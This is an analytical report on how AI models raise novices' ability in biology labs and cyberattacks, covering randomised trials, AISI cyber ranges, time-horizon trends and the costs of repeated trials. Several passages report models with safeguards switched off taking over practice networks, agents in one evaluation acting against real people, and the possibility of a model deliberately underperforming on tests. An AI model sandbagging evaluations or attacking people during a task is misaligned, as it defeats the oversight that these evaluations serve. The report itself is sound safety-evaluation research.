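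*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, September 2026) describes similar reports from trained scientists. A study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. This is weaker evidence about novices than it seems, because scientists already have the manual skills. Cells take the same time to grow whoever looks after them, so AI could do little for an expert's experiments and still help a beginner learn.

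The main evidence that models were unreliable is the reanalysis of the DNA task. Newer models have evidently improved on the mistakes it identified, but they aren't yet dependable guides to laboratory work in general. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading models the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked each to decide what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. These decisions came from professional research and were harder than the novices' tasks. The criteria were also based on what each laboratory had decided, which may not always have been the only good choice. Even so, a novice whose experiment has failed needs this kind of judgement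 about what to try next, and would struggle to supply the hint.

The participants' use of AI varied widely. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but some hardly used the models at all, and 40% never uploaded a photograph, although a picture can help a model identify what has gone wrong. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in a 2026 commentary for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the trial may therefore underestimate what people could do with more practice, or once other companies have built easier tools on top of the models.

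However, participants who used the models more or uploaded more pictures were not clearly more successful at growing cells. The estimate for heavier use is very imprecise, and people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help. If they did ask more often, their failures could hide a benefit to other participants. The trial randomly assigned access to AI, not how much people used it, so it can't show whether heavier use helped.

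The second and third explanations are also hard to separate. A badly worded question that got a wrong answer in 2025 may get a right one in 2026, in which case the user's inexperience would matter less. The reanalysis gives good reason to think that some of the mid-2025 failures were of this kind and would now be less common, but no comparable reason to think that the remaining failures at the bench would disappear.

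Both laboratory trials also assumed that the novice does the physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* points out that trained staff or an automated laboratory might do it instead. The novice's lack of manual skill would then matter much less. Whether this could succeed would depend partly on how those laboratories screen their customers, which neither trial examined.

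## Cyberattack trials that compare people of different skill

Breaking into a computer system takes no manual skill, so a trial can test a whole attack instead of one part of it. Researchers build practice systems with weaknesses, and participants usually prove they got in by finding a hidden piece of text. Unlike many real targets, a practice system usually has nobody defending it.

### The RAND trial

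*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned it because little was known about how AI affects attackers below expert level. About half of the 157 participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models. The rest worked without AI.

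RAND sorted people into skill tiers and reported results for novices and "technical participants", who were fairly advanced computer users, some with a background in cybersecurity. Participants attempted three challenges, each of which required a complete attack.

Almost nobody finished the harder challenges, with or without AI, so these say little about uplift. More people finished the easiest one.

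| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the share of people who completed the easiest challenge | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of people who finished a challenge, compared with finishers without AI | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

RAND reports that AI's effects on completion were generally not statistically significant and that evidence of a larger gain among novices was limited. The differences in speed were not significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slower people finish, their times would make the AI group look slower and hide part of the benefit. Hong and colleagues reduced this problem by including people who never succeeded.

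### Why skill tiers matter

A trial of novices alone can show that AI helps novices, but not whether it helps them more than it helps other people or brings them up to anyone else's level. Estimating a skill threshold requires success rates at several skill levels, with and without AI. RAND grades the participants for this purpose, while AISI also grades cyber tasks by the years of experience they need.

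RAND's summary doesn't include confidence intervals or the number of people in each tier. The numbers below are invented, but they describe a trial of about the same size as RAND's, with similar gains.

| Invented tier | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 12 of 40 (30%) | 19 of 40 (48%) | 18 points (−4 to 39) |
| Technical participants | 20 of 40 (50%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 5 points (−17 to 27) |

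If the cutoff is a 40% chance of success, AI lowers the skill threshold in this example from the technical tier to the novice tier. Novices with AI do almost as well as technical people without it. A trial of novices alone would have shown the same 18-point gain, but not that it closed most of the gap between novices and technical people working without AI.

Novices gained 12.5 points more than technical participants before rounding, but the interval for that difference runs from technical participants gaining about 18 points more to novices gaining 43 points more. The interval is wide because the difference combines the uncertainty of both gains. If the tiers are the same size, a trial needs about four times as many people to detect a difference between tiers as to detect an overall effect of the same size. RAND's 157 participants were therefore too few to settle which tier gained more,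 unless the difference was very large.

The starting rates matter as well. Suppose novices had gone from 40% to 58% and technical participants from 90% to 95%. Those are also gains of 18 and 5 points, but AI would have roughly doubled the odds of success in both tiers. The technical participants' gain could be smaller just because most of them would have finished without AI.

### Do novices usually gain more?

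Two earlier studies found the same pattern as RAND. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta tested 62 of its employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields. With the Llama 3 model, the non-experts completed 22% more stages of a challenge, while the experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no non-expert finished a whole challenge.

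Everyone in Meta's study worked for an hour without the model, then for an hour with it on a different challenge. The non-experts might have improved because of the practice they got in the first hour. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that some people were more rushed in the second hour because it ran into their meetings.

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) handled the order better in *Decompiling the Synergy*. They asked 24 novices and 24 experts to work out what two unfamiliar programs did, with AI help on one program chosen at random. AI raised the novices' comprehension rate by about 98%, to the experts' level. The experts gained little, and false statements from the model sometimes made them worse at spotting weaknesses.

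Estimating a threshold requires this kind of direct comparison between tiers, but the study tested one component skill rather than a complete attack. The novices weren't complete beginners, since Basque and colleagues sought people who had already used language models for this kind of work. They also relied on participants' own reports of their expertise.

A much larger comparison found the reverse. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on 1,078 teams in a three-day competition run by Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking exercises. Experienced teams with AI agents, which can take actions as well as give advice, were considerably more productive than experienced teams without them. Less-skilled teams with agents had weaker results.

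That comparison was large, but teams were not randomly assigned to use agents. Only 120 teams used them, and those teams may have differed from the other 958 in skill, effort or reasons for entering. Still, the pattern is plausible. Experts may be better at directing an agent and noticing its mistakes, which would matter most on hard challenges. On easier challenges, a model can supply knowledge that experts already have and novices lack. So which skill level gains most may depend on the task and the kind of AI, and RAND's finding about novices with chatbots may not hold for novices with agents.

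### Getting started and carrying through

RAND also found that AI helped novices most on the first questions of a challenge. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as distinct from "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout the challenge. They think AI gave novices some basic skills, some motivation to continue, or both.

The two kinds of help can affect completion differently. Suppose a task has four stages, and novices have a 40% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing each later stage they reach, which gives them a 5% chance of finishing. If AI doubled only the chance of passing the first stage, 80% of novices would pass it and 10% would finish. If AI instead multiplied the chance at every stage by 1.25, 50% would pass the first stage and about 12% would finish.

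A trial that scores people on each question could therefore find large uplift even if the completion rate has barely changed. It could also miss AI's help with the later stages. If AI gets weaker participants through the early stages, the AI users who reach the later ones will be less skilled, on average, than the people who get there unaided. The two groups could then do equally well in the later stages because AI is making up for the difference in skill.

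Other evidence also suggests that AI helps novices get started. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a small study of novice learning, found that an AI agent made the field easier to enter by giving the learner a structured orientation. The AI group's early lead in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues fits this finding.

The effect on motivation is the hardest result to apply to real attackers. A model that offers a next step can keep a discouraged volunteer going, but a determined attacker might have continued anyway. AI could also turn someone with a passing interest into someone who persists. Because of this possibility, Aguirre and colleagues advise security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers, and AI developers to avoid enabling new ones.

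### What refusals do to the estimate

Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. For 40% of them, or about a fifth of everyone with AI, the refusals led to three or more further exchanges. RAND says this made them less efficient.

The trial therefore tested models with at least some of their safeguards working, so it probably underestimates, by an unknown amount, what the same people could have done with models that refused nothing. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't wouldn't show the size of the underestimate, because people who get further into a challenge have more reason to ask for sensitive help. Those who met refusals might even have been more successful, despite the delays the refusals caused.

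Refusals may also affect the tiers differently. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 people at a 24-hour university competition, all of whom had access to an AI assistant. Of the errors caused by safeguards, 91% occurred in the conversations of people with little experience of using AI for security tasks. If RAND's novices also met more refusals, safeguards would have reduced their uplift more than technical participants', and the gap between the tiers without safeguards would be larger than the measured 18 points against 5.

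Tang and colleagues rated people separately on security knowledge and on skill with AI, much as Zhang's scheme for coding attackers does. Of the people with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64% scored in the middle or high range, while 85% of those with little of either solved at most one challenge. This suggests that skill with AI can partly replace security knowledge. However, the study measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges people had solved with AI, so the "AI experts" had also practised security. The study also didn't assign people to these groups at random, and those who had solved many challenges may have been more able to begin with.

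### Professional testers with an AI agent

The newest human trial found a much clearer effect, but among people with more experience. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Automation*, 2026) recruited 40 people who had worked in penetration testing, attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers matched them in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to test the same practice network.

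| Result | With AI agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| People who found weaknesses in internal systems | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would be extremely unlikely if AI made no difference. People with AI were about 4.3 times as likely to reach internal systems, with a rough 95% interval of 1.5 to 13 that ignores the pairing. AI evidently helped people get further, though by an uncertain amount. The researchers chose a model that would not often refuse authorised work, so refusals probably held these participants back less than they did the participants in RAND's trial.

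The pairs covered four levels of experience, but the lowest level contained only one pair, and even those two people had worked on practical projects. The trial therefore shows substantial uplift for practitioners, but not which level gained most. The highest score came from someone without AI. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar result from another comparison by Hack The Box, in which AI-assisted teams were faster but the top human team solved more challenges. At least until recently, exceptional people without AI could still do better than the average AI user.

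Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once without a human partner. It scored 76, above the average for people who used it, but never got into an internal system. The scoring gave points for each weakness found, so an agent could do well by finding many weaknesses without getting far into the network. RAND measured whether a whole attack was completed, and by that measure such a run would have failed. People sometimes improved the result by steering the agent away from an unproductive approach. One unaided run is too few to establish how often the agent would have got stuck.

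Expert reviewers also rejected 25.5% of the findings that agent users submitted, compared with about 19% for the control group. A novice who can't recognise an unsupported claim might lose more time to such errors than these practitioners did.

### What agents changed in 2026

RAND's participants used 2025 AI models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) reported that a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 had solved every challenge from the trial. Each challenge took the agent less than an hour, while people had struggled with the harder ones for up to eight hours. All the challenges together cost less than $20. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that required no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process stopped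 responding.

This makes the trial's small effects a poor guide to what novices can do now. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install the agent could solve the challenges. That inference is reasonable, but they tested the agent rather than a new group of novices, who might misunderstand its results or stop too early. In one case, a model also built on another model's earlier progress on the same system, which lowered its time and cost.

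There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an attacker with little skill who relied on AI agents to breach 14 companies, though he made serious mistakes.

Agents have since completed much harder tests. AISI reported that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's most difficult range yet. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models worked without human help, and that the network had extra protections and no deliberately planted attack route. Practice challenges usually contain a planted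 route, so this result is closer to a real attack than the earlier ones.

As agents do more, the person's skill may matter less. A challenge that an agent can finish alone will no longer distinguish between skill tiers, because novices and technical participants would both succeed by starting the agent and waiting. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. These tests would be more realistic but also more expensive, and the results would depend on how good the defenders were.

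## Grading models by the human experience a task demands

Once an AI agent can attempt a whole task by itself, researchers can test it without recruiting participants. They label each task by the experience or time a person would need, let the model attempt it, and record how often it succeeds. A randomised trial can take months, but researchers can repeat this kind of test on the same tasks for every new model.

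AISI has tested more than 30 models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was the first public summary of the results. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI uses the findings in its regular work with AI companies and national security bodies.

### Four levels of experience

AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by the kind of person who could complete them. The last column shows how many tasks at each level belong to a set of 70 that AISI uses for comparisons over time, as described in the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

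| Level | Who could complete the task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with one to three years of experience in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with three to ten years of experience, or a specialist in one area | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with at least ten years of experience and deep knowledge of several areas | 8 |

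The summary of the December 2025 report defines apprentices as having less than a year of experience, but its glossary gives them one to three years.

In most of the report's tests, a model attempts each task ten times, and AISI averages the success rates across tasks. In late 2023, models succeeded in under 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks. By the time of the report, the best models averaged about 50%. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task.

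An average of 50% could mean that a model solves half the tasks every time and never solves the others, or that it solves every task half the time. The difference matters for misuse because trying again helps only if the model can sometimes solve the task. The average also doesn't show that models are half as good as apprentices, or equal to them, because the labels are based on specialists' judgement of who could do a task. The report gives no success rates for real apprentices, who might also fail half the time.

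### Where models stand at the end of 2026

No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced set, with two other models at around 50%. A gap of two or three points means little with so few tasks, since one task in the set of 70 accounts for an eighth of the expert-level score.

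These tasks test separate skills, but a real attack has to combine many of them, so AISI also uses cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then built a series of harder ranges, ending with a better-protected network called Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

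A model with a true success rate of only about 85% would still have about a one-in-seven chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so this model may be less reliable than its perfect record suggests. How well the result applies to real networks is more uncertain. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

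A test on real software and hardware was harder for GPT-6 Astra. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of "Easy" challenges, 30% of "Medium", 39% of "Hard" and none of "Elite", the top level. Its predecessor scored 14%, 15% and 17% on the first three levels, doing no worse as the labelled difficulty rose. Chance may explain part of this, but the labels evidently don't reliably rank tasks by difficulty for AI.

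The strongest models can now complete most of the individual tasks that AISI labels expert-level. With safeguards off, they can also take over a fairly well-protected practice network without human help. AISI's tests don't show how the models would perform against defenders who notice an attack and respond.

### Task length as a measure

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also grades cyber tasks by how long an expert would take to complete them. Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks, so researchers can estimate the task length at which a model would succeed 50% or 80% of the time. This length is called a time horizon, and the method comes from METR. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

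Those 16 minutes are how long the task takes an expert, and the model may need much less time. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds on a task that could take a human expert about 12 hours.

If the time horizon doubles every D months, then after t months:

time horizon = starting time horizon × 2^(t ÷ D)

In the December 2025 report, AISI estimated a doubling time of about eight months and called this an upper bound. At that rate, a time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes in a year. In February 2026, AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months, at which the same horizon would grow to about 94 minutes in a year.

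Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, made separate estimates with the help of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table compares these estimates with AISI's and with the rate AISI calculated from METR's software tests.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, as of late 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
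| AISI, cyber tasks, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The starting date makes a large difference. Lyptus's two estimates come from the same study, but the one that starts in 2024 gives a much faster trend. By May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded even AISI's 4.7-month trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

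AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used specialists' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have attempted those under timed conditions. Even so, the estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the models before Mythos Preview is left out.

Task length is also an imperfect measure of the skill a task requires. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, but it failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks. Some long tasks may just be laborious, while some tasks that require rare knowledge may be quick for the few people who have it.

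### Biology and chemistry scores against PhDs

In biology and chemistry, AISI compares models with an expert baseline. It developed more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique, and gave them to people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience.

| Test | Expert baseline | How models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | About 40% below the baseline in 2022, ahead by 2024, about 60% above it in 2025 |
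| Chemistry questions | 48% | Behind biology, but catching up quickly in 2025 |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Ahead from mid-2024, later by almost 90% |
| Troubleshooting from images | 42% to 64%, depending on the task | Ahead for the first time in mid-2025 |

The percentages in the last column are relative to the experts' scores. A model that beats a 38% baseline by 60% scores about 61%. If the experts had scored 50%, the same model would have been only 22% ahead. The choice of experts therefore affects the lead, and AISI accepted some with a background in biosecurity policy, who may know less about laboratory technique than working biologists. AISI also uses language models to grade the troubleshooting answers, and says that checking those grades remains a major concern.

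Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests interpreting an AI safety test by asking what researchers measured and which claims that supports. The AI Security Institute's questions measure what models know, and the institute cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give.

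Models had been outperforming AISI's experts at troubleshooting for about a year when the eight-week laboratory trial began. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models still often gave the trial's participants bad advice.

AISI has also studied novices directly, in its protocol-writing trial and in the laboratory. It says that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Motivation may partly explain the second finding, since keen participants might both ask more questions and work harder. AISI's report gives no success rates for these studies, so they add little to the published trials.

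### When tests run out or tools improve

A test saturates when the best models pass almost everything in it. It then can't show which model is better, or how much further they have improved. AISI's cyber tasks were largely saturated by May 2026. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. None of the six takes an expert more than 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

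AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, because without the limit success rates are so high that it can't calculate time horizons. The limit keeps the comparison between models fair, but the results understate what the models can do. On its ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that models would probably have done better with more. Attackers who can pay for more tokens have no reason to keep to the 2.5 million limit.

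Building harder tests may not help for long. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the new models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by Constantin, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Scores can also rise without a new model. AISI spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, the instructions and software that let it use tools and work through a task. This raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points and cut the tokens needed to reach a 25% success rate to about 13% of what they had been. Attackers can make the same improvement, so a test done before release can underestimate what a model will be able to do a few months later, even if its parameters never change.

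Developers also update models under the same name. A later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. It also completed a second range, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. Plotting scores only by a model's original release date would hide these improvements.

Other problems could make scores too low. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests and found no model reasoning openly about doing this, but the search could miss a model that didn't write down its intentions.

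Test conditions have changed as well. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened agents' internet access before resuming them (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Agents tested under the earlier rules may have had an advantage over later ones.

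### When the user needs no skill in the field

An agent can do most of the work that a chatbot leaves to its user. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems "without human intervention". OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at its launch, and AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support that rating.

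Researchers testing this kind of ability have to keep their own expertise out of the result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI had human experts supervise the model for safety and check its findings, but did not let them suggest ideas or direct the investigation.

When a model can complete a harmful task this way, the main requirement for a person shifts from knowing the field to being able to obtain and direct a capable model.

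Obtaining such a model may be the harder part. The models that beat Zero Energy had their cyber safeguards switched off, while the versions available to the public normally have them on. But people can download open-weight models, which in July 2026 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests.

Some attackers already use such models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency says AI makes attackers faster and more persistent and reduces their costs, largely because they can combine existing attack software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It also says the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. The rise is therefore better evidence of AI increasing existing attackers' output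 than of it bringing in people who previously lacked the skill.

Directing an agent also takes some skill, because the user has to set it up, give it a goal and judge whether it has succeeded. Simple instructions were enough for the agent that Sperisen and colleagues tested, but researchers gave those instructions on practice systems they already understood. AISI's specialists likewise prepared Zero Energy. Neither test measured how many novices could direct an agent against a target they chose themselves.

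Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts, but only one novice in ten can obtain a version without safeguards and set it up. About 9 in 100 novices would then succeed. A perfect agent would raise that number to 10, while doubling the share of novices who can obtain and set up the agent would raise it to 18. Tests of the agent alone would detect only the first change.

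In biology, someone still has to do the physical work, or find a laboratory that will. Agents can already take on some of the computer work, and evaluators are starting to measure how much. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can recreate specialised tools whose developers published only some of the details, in some cases to prevent misuse. If agents can do this reliably, withholding those details will offer less protection, and a person will need less programming skill to get a working copy.

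## Repeating human trials as models change

Unlike a test of a model alone, a trial with people requires researchers to recruit and train a new group each time they repeat it. The results can be out of date before they are published. In the 2026 commentary for METR, Luca Righetti notes that four frontier models launched during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial. The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published its results about six months later. By November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues had found that newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants.

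A single trial therefore tests certain people using certain models at a certain time, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating it as evidence about that combination, not about AI in general. The mid-2025 result can't show what similar novices would achieve with the models of late 2026, but it gives later trials a point of comparison. Righetti says that people used to disagree widely about what novices could do in a laboratory. Now that there is a measured baseline, a later finding of, say, 15 percentage points of uplift would be easier to interpret.

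### Two trials a year

AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. Written and computer-based tests fit into that time, but an eight-week trial doesn't. This mattered less while models scored below experts on biology tests, because a low score helped to rule out serious risk. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so such tests could no longer rule out much risk.

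Righetti, in the METR commentary, proposes keeping the quick tests at every release and adding a separate series of in-depth trials, perhaps two a year at first and more later. The trials would check whether higher scores on the quick written tests correspond to better laboratory results for novices. If written scores rose between two rounds of trials, evaluators would have more reason to take the next rise seriously if laboratory results had also risen, and less if they had stayed flat. This plan is sensible, but two trials a year would provide few points for comparison, and it would stop working once models neared the maximum score on the written tests.

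The proposal applies only to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial finds that a hosted model helps novices more than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards, which it can't do with an open-weight model. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but excludes cases in which the possible harm between trials is intolerable or the wait for the next trial is too long.

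If each repeated trial took as long to publish as Active Site's did, the newest published result would always be six months to a year old, counting from the participants' last day in the laboratory. Righetti expects later trials to be faster because researchers have learned a lot about running them.

A footnote in the commentary suggests a "continuous" trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting people and observe their performance as new models appeared. This would shorten the wait for results, but people who join in March may differ from people who join in October in ways other than the model they use. The trial would therefore need to keep recruiting people for its control group too.

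### Money and staff

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti's METR commentary gives estimates of $0.4 million for a leading test of virology troubleshooting and $2.9 million for a broader test of biology research skills. By these figures, a large trial costs about as much as developing a good benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks). SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes a much bigger gap, with a benchmark costing tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and an uplift study large enough to give a clear answer costing millions.

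The cost of repeating a test matters more when the aim is to track change over time. SecureBio points out that running a finished benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of what it cost to develop, whereas a second trial needs new participants and more weeks in a laboratory. Righetti replies that models beat most benchmarks within months, so developers have to keep replacing them and the annual costs are closer than they look. That is a good reply if benchmarks are meant to show that models are still worse than experts. But SecureBio thinks that benchmarks can remain useful even when models already do very well on them, so developers wouldn't have to replace them as often.

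Most of a trial's costs are fixed, and Righetti says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. But adding a model makes the results less precise unless the researchers also recruit more people. Active Site's trial divided 153 participants between two groups and had only nine successes on its main outcome. Dividing the same participants among three groups would have left 51 in each.

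Righetti considers skilled staff a tighter constraint than money. The trial took the full attention of four people for more than a year, including time spent designing and piloting tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting. A regular series would also need staff who could teach novices to use each new model and who could search hundreds of pages of records for bad advice. Trials of expert teams would be even harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

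### What has to stay the same between rounds

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. Shen Zhou Hong, the first author of the Active Site trial, was a co-author. The interviews covered 16 studies, seven of which dealt in some way with serious misuse. One practitioner said that comparing results over time was very difficult, because even the same people would be more familiar with language models six months later. Another described reviewers asking why a study hadn't tried some other model, as if the researchers could simply rerun it.

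The table lists features that researchers would need to keep the same, or at least account for, to compare one round with the next.

| Feature | How a change could mislead |
|---|---|
| Participants | More able recruits could raise success rates in both groups |
| Tasks | Easier tasks could look like better AI, while reused tasks may have leaked |
| Time allowed | A longer trial gives people more chances to recover from mistakes |
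| Success criteria | A lower pass mark turns near misses into successes |
| Safeguards | More refusals could hide an improvement in the model's ability |
| Training in using models | A better course could raise uplift even if the models were the same |

Some of these changes would be easy to overlook. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of the original before they analysed the results. A repeat that used the original mark would make later participants look less successful. A control group in each round helps, because a change that affects both groups partly cancels out when researchers compare them.

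Models can also change within a round. Paskov and colleagues describe nine problems and rate only this one as having little or no precedent in other kinds of trial. A practitioner preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that a model refused more requests after an update that left its name unchanged, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone at the same time, the comparison with the control group can still be valid, but it measures the effect of a changing service over several weeks. If some participants get the update before others, the comparison becomes unreliable.

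Active Site let people in the AI group use new models when they were released, as a real user would. But this makes it harder to tell which model should be the baseline for a second round.

Chance is a further problem. The numbers in this example are invented, with 100 people in every group.

| Round | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with an older model | 30% | 40% | 10 points (−3 to 23) |
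| Second, with a newer model | 30% | 50% | 20 points (7 to 33) |
| Change between rounds | None | 10 points | 10 points (−9 to 29) |

The last row shows that the increase in uplift from the first round to the second could be due to chance, even though the gain is statistically significant only in the second.

### Why the control group drifts

The control group in a trial works without the model under test, but its abilities change as companies build AI into search engines and other ordinary software. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies limited the control group to basic internet search, while others allowed alternative software or even human experts. One practitioner observed that people without the new tool always have some earlier technology. Programmers, for example, had software that completed lines of code before they had AI assistants.

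Suppose the control group in the second invented round could see AI answers in their search results, and 40% succeeded instead of 30%. Uplift would be 10 points, the same as in the first round. That figure alone would not show that success with the model had risen from 40% to 50%, or that people using only a search engine had also become more capable.

Researchers can block AI answers for the control group to keep its conditions the same as in earlier trials, but the group then works less like people do now. Whether to block them depends on whether researchers want to measure what AI as a whole has added or what one more model would add.

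It is also hard to keep the control group from using AI. One practitioner expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where people in the control group probably couldn't get the drug on their own. The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two groups, and an "amnesty" after the study so people could admit to using AI without penalty. Bonuses for success might make volunteers behave more like determined attackers, but they would also give the control group a reason to cheat.

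Practice with AI also affects how well the AI group performs. A practitioner at an AI company thought that someone who had never used a language model would show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning. Researchers can measure AI experience, balance it between the groups and give everyone a course. But if they accept only people with as little experience as the participants of 2025, each round will study a less typical group than the one before. Another practitioner complained that people confuse users' current performance with AI and the performance they would reach after a few years of practice. Safety decisions often depend on the latter.

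Some people also become unwilling to work without AI. METR (2026) described this in February, after trying to repeat a study of experienced software developers. The study involved ordinary programming rather than misuse, but it is the best-documented case of a control group breaking down between rounds.

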